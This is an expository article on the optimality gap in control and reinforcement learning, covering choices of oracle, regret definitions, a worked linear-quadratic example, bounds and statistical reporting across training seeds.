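# The optimality gap: measuring learned controllers against an oracle

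## What the optimality gap is

The optimality gap is the difference between the cost of a learned controller and the cost of an oracle, a reference controller built with knowledge that the learner had to find out. Researchers in control engineering and reinforcement learning (the study of controllers that improve by trial and error) use it to measure how far a learned controller falls short of the best available. Ranking learned controllers against each other does not show this, since even the winner may be poor. On most standard test problems, nobody knows the best achievable cost. Without it, nobody can calculate the gap, as Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*.

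### Controllers, costs and seeds

A controller is a rule that maps observations to actions. A thermostat, for example, turns a temperature reading into a decision to switch the heating on or off. Reinforcement learning researchers call a controller a policy and usually write it π. The environment is whatever the controller acts on, such as a room, a robot arm or a power grid. At each time step the environment is in some state (for the room, its temperature), the controller picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state, partly because of the action and partly because of noise (random disturbances, such as someone opening a door). A controller is learned if its designers fitted it from data or by trial and error.

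Each step has a stage cost, such as the squared distance from the desired temperature plus a charge for fuel. The control cost is the sum of the stage costs over time, and the controller is meant to keep it low. When the task has no natural end, this sum may be infinite, so researchers either multiply later costs by rising powers of a discount factor γ below one or use the long-run average cost per step.

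Reinforcement learning mostly uses rewards instead of costs. The return is the sum of the rewards, and when the reward is minus the stage cost, the return is minus the control cost. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) translates other terms between reinforcement learning and control: an agent is a controller, an environment is a system, a reward is the opposite of a cost, and an episode is a trajectory with a finite number of steps. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) explains that control engineers usually want to reach a target state where the cost is zero, so they assume positive costs and minimise them.

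The word "cost" has another meaning in this literature. Researchers in safe learning often use it for a separate count or measure of unsafe events. Both meanings appear in the work of Stelian Coros and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich, who co-authored the two papers described here. In *NEORL*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2024) use *c* for the control cost, the running cost that their algorithm minimises. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use *c* for a safety cost and *r* for the reward. They look for the controller with the highest expected return among those whose expected total of *c* stays within a safety budget *d*. They keep reward and safety cost separate so that a controller cannot achieve a high return through harmful behaviour. The optimality gap measures only control cost, so safety may need its own measure.

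The oracle, written π*, is the reference controller. The size of the gap depends on what information the oracle has, so a reported gap means little unless the author states what that information is. The oracle may have only the exact equations of the system, or it may also have the future disturbances. The most common reference is the causal optimum, which is the best controller possible given the system's equations but not its future disturbances.

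Chance affects both training and testing. A training seed is the number that starts the random-number generator for one full training run, which yields one learned controller. An evaluation seed starts the generator for one test episode of a trained controller. *PORL* (2026), a study of learned scheduling for factory machines, trained each model with five seeds and tested it on 100 new problems generated from five other seeds. In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) obtain an evaluation seed by adding 10,000 to the training seed. Runs with the same seed can still differ, because computations on graphics processors are not fully deterministic. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran one game-playing algorithm twice on the same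 100 seeds and found only a small correlation between the two sets of scores.

### The gap, the relative gap and the sign

Let J(π) be the expected control cost of a controller π, averaged over starting states, noise and any randomness in the controller's own choices. The optimality gap is

J(π) − J(π*).

Zero is the best value a controller can reach if the oracle is truly optimal for the same task with the same information. The gap has the units of the control cost, which makes it hard to compare across tasks, so many authors divide by the oracle's cost:

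relative gap = (J(π) − J(π*)) / J(π*).

*PORL* uses this formula, in percent, with the makespan (the time at which the last job finishes) as the cost. Its reference comes from an exact solver with a 300-second limit. If the solver runs out of time on a problem, its schedule is only the best one found so far, and the true gap may be larger than the reported one.

When the oracle's cost is close to zero, dividing by it turns a trivial excess into an enormous percentage, so Ouerdane and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator. A fixed charge that no controller can avoid shrinks the percentage but leaves the gap in cost units unchanged. Ouerdane and colleagues also use the ratio of the learner's cost to the optimal cost, which they call relative suboptimality. This ratio is one for a perfect controller, so subtracting one gives the relative gap.

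Sources that work in rewards need a change of sign. If V(π) = −J(π) is the expected return, then

J(π) − J(π*) = V(π*) − V(π),

so the learner's figure comes first when the numbers are costs and the oracle's comes first when they are returns. Not everyone swaps the order. Ibrahim and colleagues subtract the oracle's return from the learner's and divide by the size of the oracle's, with the result that worse controllers get more negative scores. For PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, they report an average of −15.8 on a simulated vehicle. In the cost convention this is a relative gap of +15.8, or 1,580%: the excess alone is almost sixteen times what the oracle spends. Ouerdane and colleagues use both conventions and name the one in force in each caption.

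### A worked example

A system with a single number as its state is enough to show all of this. Let x be the deviation from a target, u the action and w a random disturbance with mean zero and variance one, independent from step to step. The next state is

x' = x + u + w,

and the stage cost is x² + u², which penalises both the deviation and the effort spent on correcting it. Left alone, x wanders off as a random walk. Take controllers of the form u = −kx, where k is the share of the deviation that the controller removes at each step.

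Substituting the controller into the system gives x' = (1 − k)x + w. Once the system has settled, its variance v no longer changes from one step to the next, so v = (1 − k)²v + 1, and therefore v = 1/(1 − (1 − k)²). This holds for k between 0 and 2; outside that range the deviations never settle. The stage cost is (1 + k²)x², so the average cost per step is

J(k) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (1 − k)²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives k² + k − 1 = 0. The positive solution is k ≈ 0.618, where the average cost is about 1.618.

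The theory of the linear-quadratic regulator (linear dynamics, squared costs) confirms that no other causal controller, linear or not, does better. *Any-Time Regret-Guaranteed Algorithm for Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2024) gives the optimal average cost for such systems as the trace of PW, where W is the covariance of the noise and P is a matrix determined by the system and the cost. In one dimension, W is 1 and P is the positive solution of P² = P + 1, which is again 1.618. The controller with k = 0.618 is therefore the causal optimum and can serve as the oracle.

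| k | Variance of the state | Average cost per step | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 (oracle) | 1.17 | 1.618 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.667 | 0.049 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.000 | 0.382 | 23.6% |
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 5.316 | 3.698 | 228.5% |
| 0 | grows without limit | not finite | not finite | not finite |

Suppose a learner ends its training with k = 0.5, which is 19% too low. Its average cost is only 3.0% higher than the oracle's, because the cost curve is flat near its minimum. The curve rises steeply towards k = 0, where the controller does nothing and the average cost is infinite. At k = 1, the controller cancels the whole deviation at every step, which uses more effort than is optimal.

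The row for k = 1 also shows why control cost and safety cost must be kept separate. This controller's control cost is 23.6% higher than the oracle's, but it keeps the state closest to the target. If the noise is Gaussian and a step is unsafe when the state deviates from the target by more than 3, this controller produces about 2.7 unsafe steps per 1,000, compared with 5.6 for the oracle.

Adding a fixed charge of 10 to every stage cost leaves the controller with k = 0.5 at 0.049 per step above the oracle, but reduces its relative gap from 3.0% to 0.4%.

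### The final gap and the accumulated gap

A learner's optimality gap changes as it updates its controller. Simple regret is the gap of the final controller. The term comes from the study of bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) notes that poor choices before the last step do not count towards simple regret, which is why some authors describe minimising it as pure exploration. Cumulative regret instead sums the gap over all steps or episodes of learning.

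For a controller that never changes, the cumulative gap is the per-step gap multiplied by the number of steps. With k = 0.5 the gap is 0.0486 per step, so over 1,000 steps it adds about 49 units to the oracle's total of roughly 1,618. The percentage is still 3.0%, but the cumulative gap grows linearly for as long as the controller runs. A cumulative figure therefore needs to be reported with its number of steps, because 49 units would be a very poor result over ten steps and a very good one over a million.

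A learner can do perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose it starts on target, does nothing for its first 100 steps while it gathers data, and then switches to the optimal k = 0.618 for the remaining 900. Its simple regret is zero. But the expected squared deviation grows by one at each idle step, and over all 1,000 steps the learner accumulates about 4,950 units more than the oracle, a hundred times the excess of the mediocre controller that never learned. Someone who trains in a simulator and deploys only the result can ignore this excess, but on a physical machine it comes from real deviations.

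Wendl and colleagues make this objection to earlier methods for safe exploration, whose guarantees cover only the end of training and so permit arbitrarily poor performance before it. They define cumulative regret as the sum, over all episodes, of the return of the best controller that respects the safety budget minus the return of the controller used in that episode. The learner may earn lower returns while it is still learning, but the definition requires every controller it uses to stay within the budget.

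Sukhija and colleagues study a system that never resets, so they sum the gap over single steps. The gap at each step is the expected stage cost minus the optimal long-run average cost, which is 1.618 in the example. If the sum grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average gap per step shrinks towards zero.

Other authors subtract the cost the oracle would have incurred over the same steps. *Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (2021) compares the two definitions and finds that in expectation they differ only by a constant. In the example, if the system starts exactly on target and runs with k = 0.5 for 1,000 steps, the expected regret is 48.3 units against the oracle's own run and 46.4 against 1,000 times its long-run average. The two figures differ because the oracle also starts on target, so its early costs are below its long-run average. The difference of 1.9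 stays the same in longer runs.

The choice matters more in a single run. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) separates regret against the oracle's average performance from regret against its performance on the same sample path, and shows that the difference between them depends only on the oracle's luck. A result in *Optimism-Based Adaptive Regulation of Linear-Quadratic Systems* (2017) implies that even the optimal controller has a random regret against its own average that grows with the square root of the number of steps. In the scalar system with Gaussian noise, the optimal controller's total cost over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 84 units, well above the 49 units that separate it from k = 0.5. Comparing one run of each controller could easily put them in the wrong order, which is why the gap is defined through expected cost.

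A figure labelled "regret" may not be an accumulated gap. The formula that Ouerdane and colleagues print sums, over the states the learner reaches, the stage cost of the learner's action minus that of the oracle's action. It leaves out the effect of each action on later states. In the scalar system, the controller with k = 0.5 has a stage cost of 1.25x² in a given state, while the oracle's action would have a stage cost of 1.38x². Without discounting, the formula would therefore give the worse controller a regret of about −176 units over 1,000 steps, although its true accumulated gap is +49. Their normalised optimality gap does not have this defect, because it compares total costs.

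### The thresholded gap

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks as controllers, has another quantity that goes by the name "optimality gap". It comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who wanted a summary of performance across many tasks that a few spectacular results could not dominate. Their starting point is a normalised score. On Atari video games, for instance, random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. They then choose a target γ, usually 1.0 (the letter is the same as for the discount factor, but the two have nothing to do with each other), and average the shortfalls below it:

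thresholded gap = mean of max(γ − score, 0).

Scores above the target add nothing to the gap. If an algorithm scores 0.5, 0.9 and 50 on three games, its mean score is about 17, which suggests play far beyond human ability. Two algorithms in their comparison did score above 50 on the game James Bond. The thresholded gap for this example is (0.5 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.2, which reflects the shortfall on the two games where the algorithm is below human level.

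This is useful, but it doesn't measure distance from an optimum, because the target is only the level beyond which whoever set it judged that further improvement matters little. A controller that matches average human players on every game can have a thresholded gap of zero even though much better play is possible. Agarwal and colleagues give an example from Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games. When they scaled the scores so that PPO's performance counted as 1, every other algorithm beat PPO and the gaps were small. When they scaled the same results by each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores, no score could exceed 1, so the gap equalled one minus the mean score. This version is much closer to a distance from the optimum, provided the estimated maximum is right. Where there is no natural target, they suggest plotting the gap over a range of values of γ.

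The thresholded gap also depends on the target in the scalar system. If the average cost of k = 0.1 scores 0 and that of k = 1 scores 1, as if k = 1 were the human player, the controller with k = 0.5 scores 1.10 and its thresholded gap is zero. If the true optimum scores 1 instead, the same controller scores 0.987 and its thresholded gap is 0.013. Its relative gap is 3.0% in both cases.

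## Choosing the oracle

The controller with k = 0.5 has a relative gap of 3.0% against the causal optimum. Its relative gap is 273% against an oracle that also knows every future disturbance, and negative against a mediocre reference.

### The causal optimum

The causal optimum is computed from the system's equations, the cost function, and the noise statistics. *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (2026) uses this reference. It takes the learner's expected cost and subtracts the lowest expected cost that a causal controller could reach given the true parameters.

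For linear systems with quadratic costs, an engineer finds the causal optimum by solving the Riccati equation. If the next state is Ax + Bu plus noise and the stage cost is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, the equation, in the form that Sabag, Lale and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Optimal LQR Control*, give it, is

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

The optimal controller is then u = −Kx with K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. In the scalar example, A, B, Q and R are all 1 and P is 1.618, so K = P/(1 + P) = 0.618.

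Most other systems need dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. For each state, the computer finds the action that minimises the immediate cost plus the expected optimal cost from the next state onwards, then stores that minimum for use one step earlier. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method suits only small problems. *Decision-Focused Learning for Multistage Stochastic Programs* (Krame Kadurha, Zocca and Bhulai, 2026) applies it to repair scheduling on an artificial power network with only five nodes. The learned controller had a cost 1.7% above the exact optimum without a repair budget and 1.8% above it with one. On a 14-node network, the paper compares the controller only with other methods.

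If the learner observes the state only through noisy sensors, the author must also decide what the oracle observes. *Expected Minimax Regret Rates* gives the oracle the same kind of measurements as the learner. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) uses an oracle with access to the hidden state. Measured against that oracle, even the best possible learner has a positive gap while its measurements leave the state uncertain.

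### The clairvoyant oracle

A clairvoyant oracle knows all future disturbances as well. For linear systems, Liu and Seiler (2026), in *Regret of H∞ Preview Controllers*, build it from the same Riccati solution. It applies the feedback of the causal optimum and adds a correction for each disturbance to come, with less weight on the more distant ones. In the scalar example their formula becomes

u = −0.618 (x + w₀ + 0.382 w₁ + 0.146 w₂ + …),

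where w₀ is the disturbance that will hit during the current step, w₁ the one after it, and so on.

The average cost of this oracle follows from a formula of Sabag and colleagues that treats each frequency of the noise separately, from slow drifts (ω near 0) to rapid alternation (ω near π). In the scalar system, a disturbance at frequency ω reaches the uncontrolled state with its power multiplied by g = 1/(2 − 2 cos ω), and so does an action. The formula gives the clairvoyant's cost at that frequency as

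g/(1 + g) = 1/(3 − 2 cos ω).

The noise in the example has equal power at all frequencies, so the average cost per step is the mean of this expression over a full circle. The mean of 1/(a − b cos ω) is 1/√(a² − b²), which here is 1/√(9 − 4) = 1/√5 ≈ 0.447.

The causal optimum, at 1.618, is 262% more expensive than this, although nobody can build a better controller without foresight. The gap of any learned controller π to the clairvoyant therefore has two parts:

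J(π) − J(clairvoyant) = [J(π) − J(causal)] + [J(causal) − J(clairvoyant)].

Better learning can remove the first part. The second part is the value of information, here the value of knowing the future, and training cannot reduce it. For the scalar system with k = 0.5, the total is 1.219, of which 1.171, or 96%, is the value of information. Knowing the future also makes a large difference in other systems. In simulations by Sabag and colleagues, the causal optimum's cost was about 2.2 times the clairvoyant's on an aircraft model, 2.7 times on a helicopter model and 5.1 times on a chemical reactor.

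Nearly all of the value of knowing future disturbances comes from knowing the next one. In the scalar system, a controller that knows w₀ but nothing later has an average cost of 0.618. Adding w₁ lowers this to 0.472, and adding w₂ lowers it to 0.451. *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems* (2026) allows reference controllers that look only k steps ahead. Liu and Seiler mention wind turbines as real machines with such a preview, since LIDAR sensors can measure the oncoming wind. They also prove that the gap to the clairvoyant controller shrinks to zero as the preview lengthens.

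However, their "no preview" controller has access to w₀ when it acts, while the causal controllers of Sabag and colleagues must act before they receive it. In the scalar system, this difference in convention changes the cost by 1.0 per step, more than twice the clairvoyant controller's entire cost.

Imitating a clairvoyant does not always lead to the causal optimum. It does in the scalar example, because the unknown disturbances average to zero and leave u = −0.618x. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) constructs a case where it fails. Items arrive one after another, and the controller must accept or reject each without knowing its value. A controller that plans from hindsight solutions rejects the first item because it expects to accept the better of the next two, but it could only be sure of doing so if it knew both values. It loses 0.05 of an achievable 0.5. Krame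 Kadurha and colleagues train on hindsight solutions, so their gaps of 1.7% and 1.8% include any loss this causes.

### Gaps on a single noise sequence

The clairvoyant oracle has the lowest possible cost on every noise sequence, so the gap to it is never negative, even on a single seed. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) shows this by writing the gap as a weighted squared distance between the controller's and the oracle's control inputs. The result holds only if both costs are computed on the same noise and over the number of steps for which the oracle was optimal.

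The causal optimum has no such guarantee, because it is best only on average. Suppose the scalar system starts at x = 2 and the only disturbance is −1, in the first step. The disturbance pushes the state toward zero, so a weak correction happens to be best.

| Controller | First action | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | −1.00 | 5.00 |
| Causal optimum (k = 0.618) | −1.24 | 5.62 |
| Clairvoyant oracle | −0.62 | 4.62 |

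On this sequence, the controller with k = 0.5 has a gap of −0.62 to the causal optimum and +0.38 to the clairvoyant. If the disturbance had been +1, the causal optimum would have done better than the controller. A controller that beats the causal optimum on one seed has therefore done so by luck, but a negative gap to a clairvoyant points to a mistake in the computation.

"Regret" can mean two kinds of comparison. *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Karapetyan, Tsiamis et al., 2022) defines it as the difference in cost between a controller's inputs and the best inputs in hindsight, for a given noise sequence. *Regret-Optimal Linear-Quadratic Control under Distributional Drift* (2026) uses "ex-ante regret" for the difference in expected cost between a controller and the best causal controller.

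### An inventory study with two oracles

Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, measured one learned controller against two oracles, which helps to separate the effect of missing information from that of poor learning. In their simplest problem, a retailer decides in each period how many units of a product to buy. The units arrive immediately, and unmet demand is lost. The reward is revenue minus purchase costs, storage costs and a penalty for missed sales.

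A neural network was trained on 40,000 simulated products, with a single demand history for each, and tested on 100,000 products over 500 periods. It received each product's prices, costs and last 32 demands as input, but not the distribution that generated the demands.

The optimal rule for this problem is to buy up to a fixed stock level. At that level, the probability that demand does not exceed the stock equals c_u/(c_u + c_o), where c_u is the loss from having one unit too few and c_o the loss from having one too many. The "omniscient" oracle applied this rule with the true demand distribution of each product. Despite its name, it had no access to future demand, so it is a causal optimum, not a clairvoyant one. The second oracle used the same rule and was told that demand followed a gamma distribution, but had to estimate the two parameters from the same 32 demands given to the network.

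| Controller | Average reward | Relative gap of the network to it |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient oracle | 4,567.58 | 0.41% |
| Oracle with the learner's information | 4,548.95 | 0.00% |
| Learned network | 4,548.95 | – |

The network did as well as an oracle that was given the form of both the demand and the optimal rule. Its remaining gap of 0.41% seems to come from not knowing the distribution, and it shrank when Maggiar and colleagues gave the network a longer history. But 0.41% is an upper limit on the loss this causes, because the second oracle treats its estimates as exact, and a controller that allowed for their error might earn slightly more from the same 32 demands.

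### The best controller of a fixed class

When an opponent may choose the costs and disturbances as the system runs, there is no noise distribution from which to compute a causal optimum. Hazan, Kakade and Singh (2020), in *The Nonstochastic Control Problem*, compare the learner with the best linear controller u = −Kx, where K is chosen with full knowledge of the system, the costs and the disturbances, but stays fixed throughout the run. They chose linear controllers because the optimal controller is linear when the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic.

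With other costs, the best linear controller can be poor. *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control* (Hebbar and Langbort, 2025) considers a system without disturbances whose cost is lowest at a nonzero state. Every stabilising linear controller still drives the state to zero. If the cost were (x − 5)², each would eventually incur a cost of 25 per step, while a controller that held the state at 5 would incur none. A learner could therefore beat the best linear controller by a wide margin and still perform poorly. The paper proposes the best constant input as a more suitable reference for such costs.

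Sabag and colleagues see no reason to restrict the reference to linear feedback, and argue for the clairvoyant, which no controller can beat. Hebbar and Langbort agree that the clairvoyant is the strongest benchmark, but point out that guarantees against it usually depend on the particular sequence of costs. Guarantees against a linear reference hold for every sequence, but that reference may be weak.

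### The constrained oracle

A constrained oracle is the best controller among those that satisfy the safety limits. Suppose the scalar system may deviate from its target by more than 3 in at most 4 steps per 1,000. The causal optimum breaks this limit because it has 5.6 such steps per 1,000. Among controllers of the form u = −kx that meet the limit, the one with the lowest average cost has k = 0.718. Its average cost is 1.646, which is 1.7% above the unconstrained optimum.

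Measured against this oracle, the controller with k = 0.5 has a relative gap of 1.2%, down from 3.0%, although it is unsafe in 9.4 steps per 1,000, more than twice the limit. The unconstrained optimum has a gap of −1.7%. A controller can therefore have a small or negative gap because it is less safe than the oracle, so authors who use a constrained oracle need to report how often the learner is unsafe alongside the gap.

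A common way to compute a constrained oracle is to add the safety cost, weighted by a multiplier, to the control cost and raise the multiplier until the limit holds. This can recover the constrained optimum because, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) notes, the ordinary constrained problem has no duality gap (the best bound obtainable from multipliers equals the optimum). The same paper gives an example in which a gap appears when the controller must be safe under a range of possible models. Limits that must hold at every step can go directly into the optimisation. *On the Guarantees of Minimizing Regret in Receding Horizon* (2023) computes the clairvoyant as a quadratic problem that can include safety constraints.

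The oracle's reward also depends on the exact safety limit. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) studies controllers that remember only a limited history and tighten the safety limit to allow for the resulting error. A tighter limit protects against violations but lowers the best achievable reward, so an oracle computed under it is easier to match than one computed under the original limit.

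### Stand-ins for an unknown optimum

On most tasks nobody can compute any of these oracles. Ouerdane and colleagues avoid the difficulty by building test problems around a known optimum. Other authors use a stand-in, such as a human score, the best result so far or an agent that has trained for much longer than the others. If the stand-in is s, then

J(π) − J(s) = [J(π) − J(π*)] − [J(s) − J(π*)].

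The measured gap is smaller than the true gap by exactly the stand-in's own optimality gap, and it is negative when the learner outperforms the stand-in. For example, if the stand-in were a long-trained agent that had settled at k = 1 in the scalar system, the controller with k = 0.5 would appear 16.7% better than optimal.

| Reference for k = 0.5 | Average cost of the reference | Gap | Relative gap |
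|---|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant oracle | 0.447 | 1.219 | 272.7% |
| Oracle that knows only w₀ | 0.618 | 1.049 | 169.7% |
| Causal optimum | 1.618 | 0.049 | 3.0% |
| Constrained oracle (linear) | 1.646 | 0.020 | 1.2% |
| Stand-in with k = 1 | 2.000 | −0.333 | −16.7% |

Human scores on Atari games are a familiar but weak stand-in for an oracle. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) puts the median human world record at about 4,400% on the usual normalised scale, where the human reference score is 100%. Rainbow, a leading algorithm at the time, had a median of about 200%, well above the reference but far below the records. The old reference scores remain in use. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) takes them as fixed values and describes them as a professional player's, whereas the 2019 paper calls the same baseline a beginner's.

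Comparing a controller with the best competing method can mislead in the same way. With a repair budget, the learned controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues cost at least 14% less than the next-best method on the five-node network, but 1.8% more than the exact optimum. Maggiar and colleagues found a larger contrast for products that expire after two periods. Their learned controller earned 23.1% more than a standard rule that ignores expiry, but 0.7% less than the best rule of the same type, which they had tuned on the test products.

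The network beat a common heuristic by 0.29% when deliveries took two periods to arrive and by 3.79% when they took seven. The margin could be wider on the harder problem because the network did better or because the heuristic did worse, and we cannot tell which without knowing the optimum.

### Bounds in place of an exact optimum

When the optimal cost cannot be computed, an upper and a lower bound can replace it. The cost of any tested causal controller is an upper bound U. If L is a lower bound, the true gap of a controller π with cost J(π) lies between J(π) − U and J(π) − L.

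A clairvoyant controller gives a lower bound on the optimal cost. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) describes the procedure, which is to simulate many noise sequences, find the lowest-cost actions for each given the whole sequence, and average the costs. In the scalar example this gives L = 0.447. If the best known alternative to k = 0.5 is k = 0.55, which has a cost of 1.633, the gap of k = 0.5 lies between 0.033 and 1.219. The true gap is 0.049, so these bounds are correct but too wide to be of much use. Balseiro and Brown (2019) identify this limitation in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, noting that perfect information is very valuable in many problems.

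The remedy is to charge the clairvoyant for its foresight. Brown, Smith and Sun set out the general technique in 2010 in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*. They add a penalty to the cost that punishes the use of future information. For the scalar system, one such penalty per step is

1 − w² − 2(x + u)w.

A causal controller chooses u before w arrives, so its penalty averages to zero and its expected cost stays the same. A clairvoyant controller lowers its cost by placing x + u on the opposite side of the target from the coming disturbance, which makes the last term positive.

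The penalty equals 1 + (x + u)² − x'², where x' is the next state. Over a long run, the x'² terms cancel the x² terms in the stage costs, leaving 1 + u² + (x + u)² per step. The same calculation over frequencies as before shows that the lowest average of the last two terms is 1/√5, so the lower bound rises from 0.447 to 1.447. The largest possible gap for k = 0.5 falls from 1.219 to 0.219. Multiplying the penalty by 1.618 makes the bound exact, but finding that factor requires solving the original problem. In practice, researchers build the penalty from an approximate solution, and *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) explains how to use the controller under test for this. If the resulting upper and lower bounds are close, the controller must be near-optimal.

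In *Hamiltonian Potential Optimization for Partially Observed Stochastic Optimal Control*, Bayer, Ben Naamia and colleagues (2026) apply this check to controllers that receive only noisy observations of the state. They caution that their numerical values are only diagnostics unless they control the errors in the right direction. A solver that stops before reaching the clairvoyant's true minimum returns a value too high to be a valid lower bound.

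An oracle can also produce a bound by having better communication rather than foresight. *On the Optimality of Implicit Feedback in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies decisions sent over unreliable links, for which the best strategy may depend on the whole history. An ideal feedback channel gives an upper bound on performance, and a simple workable scheme gives a lower bound. Across 60 random control problems, the two bounds were always less than 3% apart. They coincided in 75% of cases, which gives the optimal performance in those cases without solving the full problem.

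## Reporting the gap over seeds and environments

After choosing an oracle, researchers still have to estimate the gap from a limited number of training runs and test episodes. Adding test episodes reduces the effect of chance in testing but not in training.

### Training luck and test luck

Suppose an author trains N controllers with the same algorithm, each from its own training seed, and tests each one on E episodes. The N controllers will differ. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the differences to two sources: neural networks start from different random weights, and each learner then sees a different stream of data. Let s_run be the standard deviation of the controllers' expected costs, and s_ep the standard deviation of one controller's cost from episode to episode. The average cost over all runs and episodes has the variance

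s_run²/N + s_ep²/(N·E).

The table works this out for s_run = 10 and s_ep = 30.

| Runs | Episodes per run | Training term | Test term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 20 | 0.018 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 5 | 0.45 | 2.3 |

Testing each controller a hundred times longer barely reduces the standard error, because the training term stays at 20. Training four times as many controllers halves the standard error.

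An author who overlooks this may treat the 500 test episodes in the first row as 500 independent results, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 instead of 4.7. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns against the same mistake in experiments with language models, where test prompts are repeated measurements of one trained model and cannot replace further training seeds. Averaging the episodes within each run first, then computing the standard error from the N run averages, avoids the mistake because those averages contain both kinds of luck.

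The formula holds only if every run gets its own test episodes. If all five controllers are tested on the same 100 episodes, an easy set makes all five look better than they are, and the test term can be as large as 900/100 = 9 instead of 1.8.

The same formula shows how to divide compute between training runs and test episodes. If one training run takes as much compute as c test episodes, the best number of episodes per run is (s_ep/s_run)·√c, which is 300 in the example when c = 10,000. Beyond that number, extra compute is better used for another training run.

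With few runs, the author must also estimate the spread from few values, which widens the confidence interval. If the run averages are roughly Gaussian, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side with 5 runs and 2.09 with 20. In the example, the interval is ±13 units for 5 runs of 100 episodes and ±4.9 for 20 runs. The gap has the same intervals when the oracle's cost is known exactly, because subtracting a constant adds no variance.

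### How many training runs

The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the difference that an author wants to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning as a late stage of model training, measured a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds. At that spread, it takes 16 seeds per method to detect a true difference of 0.05, 44 seeds for 0.03 and about 99 for 0.02. The figures agree with the usual formula

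n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ the difference. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the example above, an author would need 69 runs of 100 episodes for each of two algorithms to detect a difference of 5 units.

Few authors train that many controllers. Agarwal and colleagues found that 3 to 10 runs were common in 2021. The survey *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (October 2026) gives 5 to 20 as the standard, usually with a mean and standard deviation. In an MIT lecture, *Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu (2024) asks for at least about 10 to 20. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs insufficient for strong claims in almost all cases, and even 30 too few when the results are heavily skewed. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer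 had already explained in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) how the number of seeds determines the risk of statistical errors.

### Common random numbers

Two controllers that face the same starting states and the same noise share much of their luck, and the shared part cancels when one cost is subtracted from the other. If the costs have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is

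σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

If both standard deviations are 30, the variance of the difference is 1,800 for independent episodes and 180 for paired episodes with a correlation of 0.9, so 100 paired episodes give as precise an estimate of the gap as 1,000 independent ones.

The effect is even larger in the scalar system. Over 1,000 steps, the total cost of the controller with k = 0.5 is about 49 units higher than that of the causal optimum. When each controller runs on its own noise, the difference between their total costs has a standard deviation of 128 units, and about 35% of single comparisons rank them in the wrong order. When both run on the same noise, their total costs have a correlation of 0.98, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 20 units, and only about 1% of comparisons rank them in the wrong order.

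Ibrahim and colleagues build this into their benchmark by storing the seeds for starting states and noise with each test problem, so that every algorithm meets the same conditions. They compute their intervals with a paired bootstrap, which for a learner and a simulated oracle works as follows:

1. For each shared episode, subtract the oracle's cost from the learner's.
2. From these differences, draw as many as there are episodes, at random and with replacement, and average them.
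3. Repeat the second step many times, for example 10,000.
4. Discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the averages. The range of the rest is the 95% interval.

Drawing the two sets of costs separately would destroy the pairing.

Running the oracle on the same episodes as the learner removes only the variation due to the choice of test episodes. Variation between training runs remains, because the oracle isn't trained. For 5 runs of 100 episodes, this pairing lowers the standard error of the gap from 4.9, with fresh episodes for the oracle, to 4.5. A bootstrap over episodes likewise captures uncertainty only about the particular controllers tested. Conclusions about the algorithm that produced them require resampling whole training runs.

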